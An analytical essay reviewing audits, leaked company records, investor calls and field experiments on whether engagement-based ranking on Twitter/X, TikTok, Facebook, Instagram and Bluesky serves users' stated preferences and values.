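*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025) reports an audit of Twitter (now X) that Smitha Milli and five colleagues ran in February 2023. They used an online survey marketplace to recruit 806 US adults who used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. More than half took part more than once, so the audit covers 1,730 pairs of feeds.

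Each participant installed a browser extension that copied the first 10 tweets of their ranked feed while hiding them from view. At the same time, the researchers downloaded the 10 newest tweets from accounts the participant followed. On average, two or three tweets appeared in both sets. The participant then rated all the tweets in one shuffled list, without being told which feed each came from.

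For each tweet, participants rated how angry, sad, anxious and happy the author seemed, and how strongly they felt each emotion themselves. If they considered the tweet political, they also judged which side it favoured, whether it attacked the other side, and how it changed their feelings about people on the left and right. Finally, they said whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter, answering "yes", "indifferent" or "no".

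| Measure | Ranked feed compared with chronological, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader's opinion of their own side | +0.08 |
| Wish to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
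| Wish to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

A standard deviation here measures how much users' average ratings of their chronological feeds differ from one another. If those averages follow a bell curve, a change of 0.47 standard deviations would move a typical feed from the 50th percentile to about the 68th for anger. A change of 0.06 would move it to the 52nd percentile for how much the user wants such tweets.

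In the ranked feed, 62% of political tweets expressed anger and 46% were hostile to the other side, compared with 52% and 38% in the chronological feed. Readers felt more of all four emotions the study measured when they saw the ranked feed. The researchers had expected it to make readers happier and less angry, because platforms test their rankings for whether people come back.

Users slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall but liked the ranked political tweets less than those in the chronological feed. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the service with the ranked feed. Ranking therefore raised engagement but, judged by users' stated preferences, added little value overall.

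The fall in users' stated preference for political tweets would count as proxy damage if stated preferences are what matters and the engagement predictions caused the fall. The predictions may not have caused it, because the ranked feed also included tweets from accounts the user didn't follow. According to *Twitter Thoughts For You* (2026), a LessWrong post about the feed, Twitter said in 2023 that about half of its For You posts came from accounts the user followed. Participants may have disliked some political tweets because strangers wrote them, and a chronological feed that included strangers' tweets might have done no better.

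The participants were younger than Twitter users in general, and 77% leaned left. The main political results held for participants on both sides, except that those on the left didn't feel measurably better about their own side. Participants might have misjudged how angry an author was, so the researchers also had GPT-4 label the tweets, and its labels showed the same overall pattern.

### The same tweets ranked by users' answers

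Milli and her co-authors then used the answers to build a third feed for each user. They gave every tweet 1 point for a "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for a "no", and kept the 10 tweets with the most points, breaking ties at random. The new feed contained less anger, sadness and anxiety than Twitter's ranked feed, and more happiness. It was also less partisan and less hostile.

Nearly all of the fall in partisanship came from dropping tweets by the other side. Similarly, the new feed contained fewer attacks on the reader's own side than Twitter's feed did, but attacks on the other side were about as common. Readers' feelings about the two sides didn't differ significantly between the two feeds, so the new feed was more pleasant but may not have made its readers any fairer to their opponents.

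Compared with the chronological feed, Twitter's ranking raised the other side's share of political tweets from 11% to 16%, while it raised the share from the user's own side only from 48% to 50%. A feed built on stated preferences could therefore become more of an echo chamber than one built on engagement.

This drawback may be avoidable. Many tweets had equal scores, and when the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility to the other side, the feed became much less hostile without showing more tweets from the user's own side. The drawback may also depend on which groups are involved. The paper contrasts its result with a study of Facebook by Agan and colleagues, in which engagement ranking favoured posts from people of the user's own race or religion and ranking by stated preferences reduced this bias.

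Each user in the test had rated only about 18 different tweets, and Twitter's engagement ranking had picked roughly half of them. So the new feed could drop only about eight tweets per user, and it couldn't add polite disagreement that users might have welcomed. But the test used each user's actual answers. A platform would have to predict the answers for millions of posts that nobody had rated, so its feed would match users' preferences less closely.

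### Users' values and the posts that X promotes

A later audit asked people about their values in life rather than about individual posts. For *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) recruited 715 US users of X in September and October 2024, with quotas to match the country's mix of ethnicity, gender and party. Participants rated the personal importance of 19 values, such as tradition, caring and hedonism, and a browser extension collected their For You and Following feeds. The Stanford HAI article describes this same study.

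The researchers used a language model trained on human judgements to label the values each post expressed. They then took the posts from accounts each user followed and estimated which values made a post more likely to reach the For You feed. Because this comparison includes only followed accounts, posts from strangers can't explain the result, though they might explain the result of the 2023 audit.

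X promoted posts that expressed tradition, obedience to rules and the security of society, and demoted posts that expressed caring, dependability and concern for nature. The researchers compared this pattern with each user's own values using a rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists are in the same order, −1 if they are in opposite orders, and around 0 if they are unrelated.

| Compared with the user's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
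|---|---|---|
| Posts from followed accounts | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Posts X promoted to For You | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| What users believed X promoted | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| Posts the user liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts the user reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts the user replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

The average correlation for promotion was weak, at −0.15. A replication found a similar correlation for Democrats (−0.20) but a slightly positive one for Republicans (0.04). The difference between the parties is therefore better supported than the claim that X's promotion conflicts with everyone's values.

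A negative correlation also doesn't mean the feed as a whole conflicted with users' values. Suppose someone who values caring more than tradition follows accounts that publish 30 posts about caring and 10 about tradition, and the For You feed includes 12 of the posts about caring and 5 of those about tradition. X has promoted tradition more strongly, since it showed half of the posts about tradition and only 40% of those about caring. But the user still sees more than twice as many posts about caring.

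It's also unclear how much of the pattern comes from personalisation. The researchers appear to have estimated one set of promotion effects for the whole sample and then compared it with each person's values. If so, the pattern could appear even if X had learned nothing about what individual users dislike. Showing everyone the same extra posts about tradition would also produce a negative average, provided most people value caring more than tradition.

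People's values are a less reliable guide to a good feed than their answers about particular posts. Someone who cares little about tradition may still want to read about a royal funeral, and someone devoted to protecting nature may prefer to see football on X. Participants in the audit weren't asked whether they wanted the posts that X promoted.

### How a few replies could change a feed

Epstein and colleagues suggest that replies explain the mismatch. People mostly liked and reposted things that fitted their values, but they sometimes replied to argue. X could treat these replies as a sign of interest and show the user more similar posts, which would lead to more angry replies for it to learn from.

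Replies made up only 6.8% of users' likes, reposts and replies, but X's 2023 code weighted a predicted reply 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. If all the other interactions had been likes and the predictions had matched users' behaviour, replies would have supplied about 66% of the total score from these actions. With the August 2026 weights, which make a reply worth 10 likes, the share would be about 42%.

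There is little evidence about what people reply to. The researchers recorded 961 interactions by 149 people, which implies only about 65 replies, split between supporters of different parties. The correlations for replies are close to zero for both parties' supporters. Epstein and colleagues say their results are consistent with the explanation but that it still needs a causal test, such as changing how a feed responds to replies for a randomly chosen group of users.

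The difference between the parties may have other causes. Epstein told 404 Media (*X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*, 2026) that X may have more right-wing content, or that Democrats may be more inclined to engage with posts they disagree with. The study did find that the posts with the most engagement across X matched Republicans' values better than Democrats'.

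In a post quoted by 404 Media, Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, agreed that the algorithm had once favoured replies but said this was "no longer true". He called the reply predictor the largest cause of "ragebait", or posts designed to provoke anger. He said that in July 2026 X multiplied the predictor's contribution by 15 when the post came from a friend, and that ragebait fell about tenfold.

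In the earlier example, the attack on a politician had an 8% chance of a reply and scored 0.42 in total. If a friend's holiday photo had only a 1% chance of a reply, that would add 0.05 to its score at a weight of 5. A 15-fold boost would raise this to 0.75, enough to put the photo above the attack without changing the predictions for either post.

X has not published a definition of ragebait or data on the fall, so Bier's figure is hard to assess. Bier had earlier announced a "small tweak" to show people more from accounts that they follow and that follow them back, which was probably the same change. There is some independent sign that feeds changed, as *Twitter Thoughts For You* found that the share of For You posts from followed accounts had risen from 27% in April to 37%. That result comes from only one person's feed and does not show that ragebait fell. Other users reported feeds made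 up almost entirely of posts from accounts they followed, and some of them missed the variety.

If Bier's figure is roughly right, X removed most of the ragebait mainly by changing how much it valued a reply, without making its predictions less accurate. The old predictor may have been quite accurate, since people reply to things that make them angry. Its predictions made the feed worse because X gave an angry reply to a stranger as much weight as a friendly reply to a friend.

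### Whether a smarter algorithm drifts further from users

Neither audit varied prediction accuracy, so neither can test the Stanford HAI article's claim that smarter algorithms drift further from their users. X may well have improved its predictions in the more than a year and a half between the audits, but they measured different things, so comparing them doesn't reveal a trend either.

The article also says that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with, which is broader than what the paper found. Likes and reposts, which made up 93% of the recorded interactions, tended to go to posts that matched users' values. Only Democrats' replies went slightly more often to posts that didn't match their values.

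These results suggest that the effect of better prediction depends on which actions a model predicts better. If X became better at predicting likes and reposts, its feed would probably move closer to users' values. If it became better only at predicting replies, the feed might move further from Democrats' values and slightly closer to Republicans'. In the worked model's terms, likes and reposts seem to carry more information about value, and replies more about pull.

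Poor personalisation could be part of the problem. The posts that got the most engagement across X matched users' values less well than the posts those users liked and reposted themselves. If the 2024 ranker relied heavily on a post's overall popularity because it couldn't predict what a particular user would like, it would have promoted popular posts that many users didn't care for. Better predictions of each user's own likes would then have narrowed the gap. The audit doesn't show whether this happened, but its data fit this explanation about as well as they fit the claim that X predicted its users' behaviour too accurately.

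A direct test would repeat an audit before and after an upgrade, with the same users and fixed weights. X's move to a transformer-based ranker in 2026 would have been a good opportunity, but X also changed its weights between 2023 and August 2026. Researchers could instead compare users whose behaviour X predicts well with users whose behaviour it predicts badly. They would need X's help and would have to allow for other differences between the two groups, since the most predictable users are probably also the most active.

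### How far to trust what users say

These audits treat users' answers as a better guide to value than their clicks. The main argument for this is that people answering a survey have time to think. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (2023) compared recommendations based on what people actually wanted to read with recommendations based on what they ideally wanted to read. People were more likely to choose the recommendations based on their actual preferences, and enjoyed them more. But they felt that the recommendations based on their ideal preferences were a better use of their time, and they were more willing to pay for the service that provided these and to use it again.

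So people's considered wishes predicted something that their choices did not. As with Instagram's satisfaction scores, the result depends on whether the survey question is about enjoyment or about being better off. The question in the 2023 audit, whether people want to see tweets like this one, is somewhere between the two.

Another problem with surveys that ask about a feed in general is that users have to rely on memory. In the study by Epstein and colleagues, users of both parties overestimated how well X's promotion of posts fitted their values. They may have remembered the posts they liked and forgotten the ones they scrolled past. The 2023 audit largely avoided this problem by showing each tweet next to the questions about it.

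People may also give answers that make them look good. A participant who enjoys insults aimed at the other party may not want to admit it to a researcher. This would affect ratings of both feeds, but the ranked feed contained more political tweets with such insults, so embarrassment could account for some of its lower score. The size of this effect is unknown because the audit had no independent measure of what participants privately wanted.

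*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) compares the posts that Americans aged 18 to 24 react to with the posts they say they want. Participants first had one minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight Facebook posts and react by instinct. Half the posts came from reliable sources, such as established news outlets and science magazines, and half from unreliable or highly partisan ones. Participants then saw eight new posts of the same kinds and divided 10 coins among them to show what they would want in an ideal feed.

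Participants gave significantly more coins to the reliable sources but didn't engage with them significantly more. Of the 38 people who qualified and completed the survey, 34 engaged with a low-quality post despite giving that type of content one coin or none, which the researchers counted as a gap.

That definition makes gaps easy to find. Someone with no preference who spread the coins as evenly as possible across the eight posts would give one coin to each of six posts and two coins to each of the other two. If this person then tapped on the wrong unreliable post, they would count as acting against their stated wishes. The one-minute limit also encouraged quick reactions, which may explain part of the gap. The researchers excluded the four people without a gap from the follow-up interviews because they wanted to learn how people explain the gap, not how common it is.

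In the interviews, 20 participants each arranged 15 posts into an ideal feed for a fictional person, such as a young conservative or a liberal activist. Kim and colleagues used fictional people partly so that participants wouldn't feel judged on their own tastes. Participants put trustworthy sources near the top and mixed left and right about as much as a feed ranked by total engagement did. This mix seems to contradict the echo-chamber result from Twitter, but Twitter users said what they wanted to see themselves, while these participants decided what would be good for somebody else. People may recommend more balanced news to others than they would choose for themselves.

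A stated preference can also be sincere but hard to act on. Two participants wanted an educational and trustworthy feed but didn't know which outlets were reliable, so they chose attention-grabbing posts, much as an engagement ranker would. Another said a person might feel liberal on some days and not on others. Such users' ratings of individual posts would reflect what looked trustworthy to them that day, which might not match the kind of feed they wanted.

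Values stated in general terms avoid some of these problems. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2025) built feeds that users can steer with such values. However, Epstein warned in the interview with 404 Media that these feeds could become "value echo chambers".

### What TikTok does when users change course

Platforms already collect some stated preferences through buttons such as "Not interested". Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, tested how TikTok responds to this button and to later behaviour that contradicts it. They used automated accounts that each watched every video on one topic (cooking, fitness or sports betting) and skipped the rest. Within 200 videos, the topic made up 38% to 45% of the account's feed. For accounts that skipped everything, the figure was 8.5% for cooking and 1.5% for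 the other two topics.

The researchers then copied each account's viewing history onto new accounts, so that accounts with the same history could behave differently from then on. In an initial test, cooking videos made up 30.5% of the next 200 videos for accounts that kept watching them, 16% for accounts that skipped them, and 4.75% for accounts that marked each one "Not interested". The last figure was statistically indistinguishable from the share in a feed with no personalisation.

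The button therefore works, at least for an account that uses it every time. It also gives the recommender data for predicting what users will dislike, which is one way greater accuracy can help them. But TikTok puts the button in the "Share" menu or behind a long press on the video, so many users may never find it.

The main experiment had five runs for each topic. In it, some accounts rejected a topic for 200 videos and then went back to watching it. Kaplan and colleagues counted a relapse when such an account then received significantly more videos on the topic than an otherwise identical account that kept rejecting it.

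| Topic | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after "Not interested" |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

The explicit answers had a more lasting effect on TikTok's feed than skipping did, but in a third of the runs renewed watching still overrode them. Real users may have a different experience because they like, share and comment on videos, develop new interests, and rarely reject a topic 200 videos in a row.

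When a feed resumes showing videos that a user rejected, whether it has failed depends on why the user started watching them again. Someone who rejects cooking videos during a diet may want them back afterwards, and the feed is then right to follow their behaviour. Someone trying to stop gambling may watch a betting video in a weak moment and still want such videos kept out of their feed. TikTok has the same record of both users' behaviour, so it would have to ask them again to distinguish the two cases.

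## What company records show

Outside researchers who audit a feed can see which posts reach the top, but not what the platform predicted about each one. The company has its predictions, the reactions that followed and its own user survey results, so it could check directly whether users became more or less satisfied as its predictions improved.

Outsiders see only the figures that companies publish for investors, the documents that employees leak, and those that lawsuits force companies to hand over. These sources can conflict. In Nieman Lab's *Facebook is blocking access to data about how much misinformation it spreads*, the media scholar Ethan Zuckerman pointed to leaked documents suggesting that Facebook was doing far worse than it claimed at limiting misinformation about Covid-19 vaccines.

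### The gains Meta reports to investors

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and Threads, regularly tells investors how much its ranking improvements have increased use.

| Quarter | Reported gain | Technical changes described |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | Time spent: +5% on Facebook, +10% on Threads | Better model designs, more data about users' interests |
| Q4 2025 | Views of Facebook posts and videos: +7%; time on Threads: +20% | A simpler ranking design on Instagram that can use longer histories |
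| Q1 2026 | Time on Instagram's short videos (Reels): +10%; Facebook video time in the US and Canada: +9% | Training histories twice as long on Instagram, faster handling of new posts |
| Q2 2026 | Visits to Instagram: +0.15% | A new Reels model that uses more of each user's history and runs faster |
| Q3 2026 | Reels watch time: over +4% on Instagram, +1% on Facebook | Scoring videos as a sequence, a retuned watch-time signal, a new retrieval model |

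In Meta's *Third Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025), Zuckerberg gave the 2025 figures for time spent and credited them to more relevant, higher-quality recommendations. Meta's *Fourth Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2026) reports that, because of further gains the next quarter, Facebook product launches brought in more money than in any other quarter in two years. In Meta's *First Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), Zuckerberg told investors that the returns from improving engagement were increasing.

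The Reels upgrade described in Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026) shows the clearest link between accuracy and engagement. Susan Li, the chief financial officer, said the new model draws on deeper user history "to improve predictions" and called it the largest single improvement to Reels ranking so far. Use rose by an average of 0.15%, which would mean five or six more visits a year for somebody who opens Instagram ten times a day. This increase is about three times the effect on visits that Chen and colleagues measured when Instagram gave weight to predicted shares outside the app.

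The figures for the third quarter of 2026 are harder to interpret. According to Eastmoney's *Muse点燃AI增长新叙事！Meta财报会* (2026), a Chinese translation of the call, Instagram began scoring batches of videos together instead of one at a time and changed its watch-time signal. The 4% gain could come from better predictions, a change in what the ranking rewards, or both.

Together, the calls are good evidence that more accurate ranking raises engagement, but much weaker evidence that it gives users more value. In their prepared remarks from October 2025 to July 2026, Meta's executives gave no figures for how satisfied people were with their feeds or whether they regretted the extra time. Li described reshares and time spent as strong signs that the system was matching content to users better, but both are forms of engagement. The rise in visits is somewhat better evidence of value, at least in the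 model by Kleinberg and colleagues, where people are more reflective when they decide whether to open the app.

Meta has also started letting Instagram users write instructions for their recommendations in plain language, and Facebook has a similar tool called "Shape Your Feed". Li reported retention above 80% among people who use the Facebook tool. Retention is again a measure of behaviour, and it doesn't show whether their feeds came closer to what they had asked for.

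Meta also now uses a language model to label every public Reels and feed post on Instagram on dimensions "from topics to tone". This resembles the harmful upgrade in the worked model, where a ranker that knew about topics learned to detect tone. The labels could help a ranker find posts that provoke people. They could also help it hold such posts back, since Meta makes them available for enforcing its content rules as well as for ranking. Zuckerberg expects language models to help feeds reflect people's goals, but Meta gave no measurements on the calls of whether they do.

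The size of the gains is uncertain too. Meta credited its work in the last quarter of 2025 with a 20% rise in time on Threads, and in the third quarter of 2026, time per user was just over 20% higher than a year earlier. If both figures are right and comparable, later improvements added very little, or some of the earlier gain faded. Newer users who spend less time on the app may also have lowered the average.

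### Facebook's points for "meaningful social interactions"

In 2018 Facebook changed its feed to favour what it called meaningful social interactions, or MSI. According to The Wall Street Journal, Zuckerberg said the aim was to strengthen bonds between users and improve their wellbeing. Facebook wanted people to interact more with friends and family and spend less time passively consuming professional content, which research had suggested was bad for their mental health. Facebook was therefore trying to find a better proxy for value to users.

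Internal Facebook documents that became public in 2021 describe the points system used to rank posts in the news feed. A like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text was worth 5, and a substantial comment or a reshare with text was worth 30. Further multipliers depended on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. The 30-to-1 ratio between substantial comments and likes is close to the one X used for replies and likes in 2023.

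People comment to argue as well as to congratulate a friend. The Wall Street Journal (2021) described an email in which Jonah Peretti, the head of the media company BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook about what its new ranking rewarded. A BuzzFeed post titled "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying" had received 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments. Many of the comments criticised BuzzFeed for the post or were part of arguments about race. If every comment had counted as substantial, the ranking would have given the comments as much weight as 480,000 likes. Peretti said that news videos and articles on self-care and animals, meanwhile, had trouble finding an audience.

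BuzzFeed depended on Facebook for its readers, so it had an interest in attacking changes that reduced its reach. But Facebook's researchers reached a similar conclusion. News Media Alliance's *The Facebook Files Reveal Direct Knowledge of Harmful Policies and Practices* quotes an internal memo's warning that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent" among reshares. The Alliance represents news publishers, who also lost out from the change, but the quoted words come from Facebook's staff.

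The memo's finding doesn't show how much of the problem the 2018 change caused, because reshares might already have contained more misinformation than other posts. Finding out would require comparing posts from before and after the change. Germano and colleagues compared surveys from the two periods, but these measured polarisation rather than misinformation.

Facebook's spokesman, Andy Stone, replied that the company's ranking changes were not to blame for the world's divisions. Political division has many causes, so this is a reasonable answer to anyone who blames the ranking changes for it. But his reply doesn't address the researchers' narrower point that the posts people reshare are unusually likely to be harmful.

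Li's description of reshares as a sign of good matching and the researchers' warning can both be true. A user may enjoy a false rumour about a politician they dislike and reshare it. The recommender has matched the post to that user's tastes, but the people who see the reshare end up less well informed.

### A model that predicted what would happen after a reshare

Facebook also added a model called "downstream MSI" to its ranking, which predicted engagement further along a chain of shares. A post could rank higher because of how other people were predicted to react if the user shared it.

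Suppose a graduation photo scores 1.9 points for the viewer's own likely reactions, and a vaccine rumour scores 1.0. The viewer is unlikely to share the photo but has a 4% chance of sharing the rumour. A rough model expects each share of the rumour to bring in 20 points of reactions from other people, which adds 0.8 to its score and leaves it just below the photo. A better model correctly expects 60 points. This adds 2.4, and the rumour goes to the top. (All these numbers are invented.)

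In this example, better prediction makes the viewer's feed worse because Facebook rewards downstream reactions, which have little to do with the viewer. If the ranking ignored those reactions, predicting them better wouldn't affect the feed.

Facebook stopped using the model for posts about civic affairs and health. A leaked, undated Facebook planning document proposes removing the model's influence from all content and cites "proven effects on misinformation" from the narrower change. One reason for extending the change was that Facebook's software failed to identify many civic posts in countries the company considered at risk. The same document proposes showing people fewer posts that had already passed through two or more reshares, a change that also had proven effects on misinformation and inflammatory content.

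This is some of the strongest public evidence that acting on a prediction of engagement made feeds worse. But the planning document gives no figures for the effects, and Facebook tested removing the prediction altogether rather than making it less accurate. The harm could therefore have come from the weight Facebook gave to downstream reactions, regardless of how accurately it predicted them. X's later changes to how it uses predicted replies are hard to interpret for the same reason.

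The proposal included a plan to measure its effects on misinformation and inflammatory posts, and on "core growth metrics like MSI". A change that reduced harmful content could therefore still score badly on MSI, the measure that the 2018 ranking was designed to increase.

### The test of posts that were "bad for the world"

A conflict of this kind arose at Facebook in 2020. *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020), published in *The New York Times*, described disputes inside the company around that year's US election, including one over a series of experiments called "P(Bad for the World)", where P stands for probability.

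Facebook asked users whether posts were good or bad for the world. According to Input, posts that many people had seen were more likely to be rated bad. Facebook then trained a model to predict which posts users would consider bad for the world, and ranked those posts lower in the feed. In early tests, people saw fewer of these posts but also opened Facebook less often.

According to an internal Facebook memo quoted by SFist (2020), the results were good "except that it led to a decrease in sessions", so the team tried a different approach. Gizmodo reported that the strict version also reduced time spent, and that Facebook adopted a less aggressive version that had a smaller effect on both.

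A weaker version can leave the attack on a politician from the earlier example above the comet photograph. The attack's engagement score was 0.42, compared with 0.25 for the comet. Suppose the new model gives the attack a 60% chance of being bad for the world and the comet a 0% chance. A strict rule that cuts a post's score by the full 60% lowers the attack to 0.17, well below the comet. A rule half as strong cuts it by 30%, to 0.29, so it stays on top. Facebook may have used a different formula, but any weaker penalty will leave in place some posts that a stricter one would have moved down.

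Facebook's finding that widely seen posts got worse ratings fits the earlier model in which value peaks at a moderate level of engagement. The ratings could also simply reflect subject matter, since widely seen posts are often about politics, and few people would rate a relative's holiday photo as bad for the world.

It's less clear that the strict version would have been better for the users themselves. The question was about a post's effect on the world, and someone can enjoy a post they consider harmful to society. If people opened Facebook less because the feed had become duller, they lost something they valued, even if everyone else gained. If they had been opening it out of habit, or to follow arguments that upset them, they may have been better off. The reports of the test mention no survey of how satisfied users were with the milder feed.

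The test shows that better prediction can reduce harmful posts. The team added a model that predicted people's considered judgements, and the feed then contained fewer posts that users objected to. Facebook held back on using the model because it reduced visits.

If a company rejects every change that reduces visits, it will keep the improvements to its feed that also raise engagement and discard many that don't. Over several years, this could widen the gap between engagement and value to users even if the predictions never became more accurate.

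Facebook made a similar choice about news. After the election it temporarily gave more weight to its internal quality scores for publishers, which brought more authoritative sources into the feed. Some employees asked to keep the change. Guy Rosen, who led platform integrity at the company, told the *Times* that Facebook had never planned to make it permanent.

### What the court cases have added

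Lawsuits can force a company to disclose research that it would not publish. In the largest case so far, US states sued Meta over Instagram's and Facebook's effects on children. The California Attorney General alleged that Meta had built features that drive compulsive use and had misled the public about the risks. The trial began on August 18, 2026, and ended in a settlement eight days later.

Before the case settled, the jury heard from Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, and from current and former employees. Lawyers had also expected to call Zuckerberg. According to Insurance Journal's *Meta Agrees to Pay Up to $18 Billion Over Social Media Claims* (2026), some of the employees who testified had studied how teenagers use tools meant to reduce problematic use. Such research could show whether people who want to spend less time on a service manage to do so, and whether improvements to the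 feed make that harder.

Meta agreed to pay $12.19 billion over ten years, rising to $17.1 billion if other platforms accept similar terms. It also agreed to change its apps, and Meta (2026) lists daily time limits that teenagers can't turn off, a default block at night and muted notifications during school hours. These measures limit when and for how long teenagers use the apps, however accurate the ranking is.

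An earlier test case also ended before trial. The court had chosen it from about 1,200 similar cases to see how a jury would respond to the arguments. A school district in rural Kentucky had sought more than $60 million for a 15-year programme to deal with mental health and learning problems that it blamed on social media. Fortune (2026) reports that TikTok, Snap, YouTube and Meta all settled with the district on undisclosed terms in May 2026, a month before the trial was due to start.

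More evidence may still come out in the thousands of suits from individuals and school districts. EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026) notes that the settlement doesn't directly affect those suits. But even a verdict against a company might not show much about prediction accuracy, because a jury could find that an app's notifications, endless scrolling or ranking harmed children without having to decide how much each contributed.

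### Selective records and combined changes

People with an interest in the outcome choose most of the company records that become public. Meta's executives pick results that will please investors, while leakers and plaintiffs look for evidence of harm. These records might therefore omit upgrades that made users happier but had no effect on visits, as well as experiments that tested for harm and found none.

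The published results also lack the details needed to judge them. When Meta says that a ranking change raised time on Reels by 10%, it doesn't say how many people were in the comparison, how long the comparison ran or how uncertain the estimate is. The length matters because early gains can fade, as one of Instagram's did within eight weeks. The reports on "bad for the world" don't include how much visits fell, so outsiders can't tell how much engagement Facebook would have had to give up for a better feed.

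Changes to accuracy and changes to weights are often impossible to separate. The combined Reels update from the third quarter of 2026 shows how this could mislead even someone with access to the user surveys. Suppose the company had tried each part of such an update separately, with these invented results:

| Prediction model | Weight on watch time | Change in watch time | Change in satisfaction |
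|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 0 | 0 |
| New | Old | +3% | +1% |
| Old | New | +1% | −2% |
| New | New | +4% | −1% |

The better model made users more satisfied, but the new weight lowered their satisfaction by more. A company that compared only the old system with the complete update would see people watching more and enjoying it less, and might wrongly conclude that better prediction had harmed them. To separate the two effects, it would need to survey four test groups, one for each combination of old or new model and old or new weight.

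## Experiments that change what is predicted

If the problem is that platforms predict engagement, they should be able to help their users by predicting something better. The audit by Milli and her co-authors, the simulated credibility ranking on Reddit and Facebook's "bad for the world" test all suggest that they can. But the first two only rearranged posts that people had already seen, and little is public about the third. Since 2024, researchers have changed the target on people's real feeds for weeks or months.

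### Three feeds on Bluesky

Bluesky, a social network similar to X, allows custom feeds, so outsiders can test their own ranking algorithms without the company's help. William Brady of Northwestern University and ten colleagues did this around the 2024 US presidential election and published the results in *Nature* in 2026. According to Northwestern's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment*, they randomly assigned 2,000 Democrats and Republicans to one of three feeds for eight weeks. One feed ranked posts by predicted engagement, another was chronological, and the third, which the researchers called "diversified extremity", reduced the reach of the small number of extreme accounts that post the most.

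The engagement feed contained roughly 37% more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed before the election, and nearly 80% more after it. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) reports a 57.3% increase in political posts after the election, so the figure of nearly 80% may apply to outrage. Across all of Bluesky, nearly a quarter of posts were political and 6% were toxic.

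The engagement feed also distorted what people believed about others. Its users overestimated how much their network disliked the other party, and they thought their network was less tolerant of toxic posts than it was. Brady suggests that toxic posts often come with an argument attached, which makes them look unwelcome. (A quotation in the university's release gives the opposite direction, but the release also says the result surprised the researchers, which fits only this version.)

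The diversified feed contained less toxicity and outrage than the engagement feed, and its users judged their network's norms more accurately. After the election, they also said they enjoyed Bluesky more than users of the engagement feed did.

How much the fall in toxicity shows depends on how the third feed worked, which two sources describe differently. Kellogg Insight reports that it only reduced the prominence of accounts that engagement ranking amplifies, regardless of content. Northwestern University reports that it also made toxic posts less likely to appear and constructive ones more likely. If so, the fall in toxicity mainly confirms that the ranker worked as designed. The rise in enjoyment is better evidence, because none of the three feeds ranked posts by enjoyment.

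Users of the engagement feed didn't post, like or share significantly more than the others, which is odd because an accurate predictor of their reactions should have drawn more of them. According to Kellogg Insight, hardly anyone in the study engaged with the toxic or outraged posts at all. The feed seems to have spread whatever a small, active minority reacted to, as in the model by Germano and colleagues. Most participants didn't react to such posts, so a ranker that predicted each person's engagement more accurately might have shown them less outrage. They may still have stopped to read the posts, though, and a ranker that predicted reading time could then have kept those posts in their feeds.

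Bluesky's users lean left, and eight weeks is a short time for habits to change.

### Five rankers on Facebook, X and Reddit

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a larger experiment over the same election. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* tested five rankers on 9,386 Americans for up to six months. Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted the first few dozen posts each platform had chosen for them and sent the text to the researchers' server, which returned an altered feed within half a second. The control group's posts also went to the server but came back unchanged, so any delay affected everyone equally.

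Two of the rankers used Google classifiers that detect "bridging" qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning. One of these also moved down posts with insults or moral outrage. Diverse Approval replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both an average Democrat and an average Republican would find valuable. Challenging Stereotypes replaced political posts with surprising ones, such as one in which a Democratic politician rejects reparations. Add News inserted articles from 95 reliable outlets, matched to topics the user had been seeing.

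The table shows each ranker's effects relative to the control group. Polarisation combines how warmly people feel towards each party's voters with how comfortable they are having friends from each party. The experience index covers whether people had recently made a meaningful connection, learned something useful, or seen something upsetting or bad for the world. An asterisk marks results significant at the 5% level.

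| Ranker | Polarisation (standard deviations) | Experience (standard deviations) | Facebook, minutes a day | X, minutes a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridging up | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 |
| Bridging up, toxic down | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.37* | +0.48* |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.46* | +0.36* |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51* |
| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.38* | +0.19 |

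Taken together, the five rankers reduced polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. People felt about 40 degrees warmer toward their own party than toward the other on a 100-degree scale, and the rankers narrowed that gap by about 1.5 degrees, just short of significance at the 5% level. Wellbeing didn't measurably change. Judging from the published standard error, the average effect on it was probably no larger than 0.04 standard deviations in either direction.

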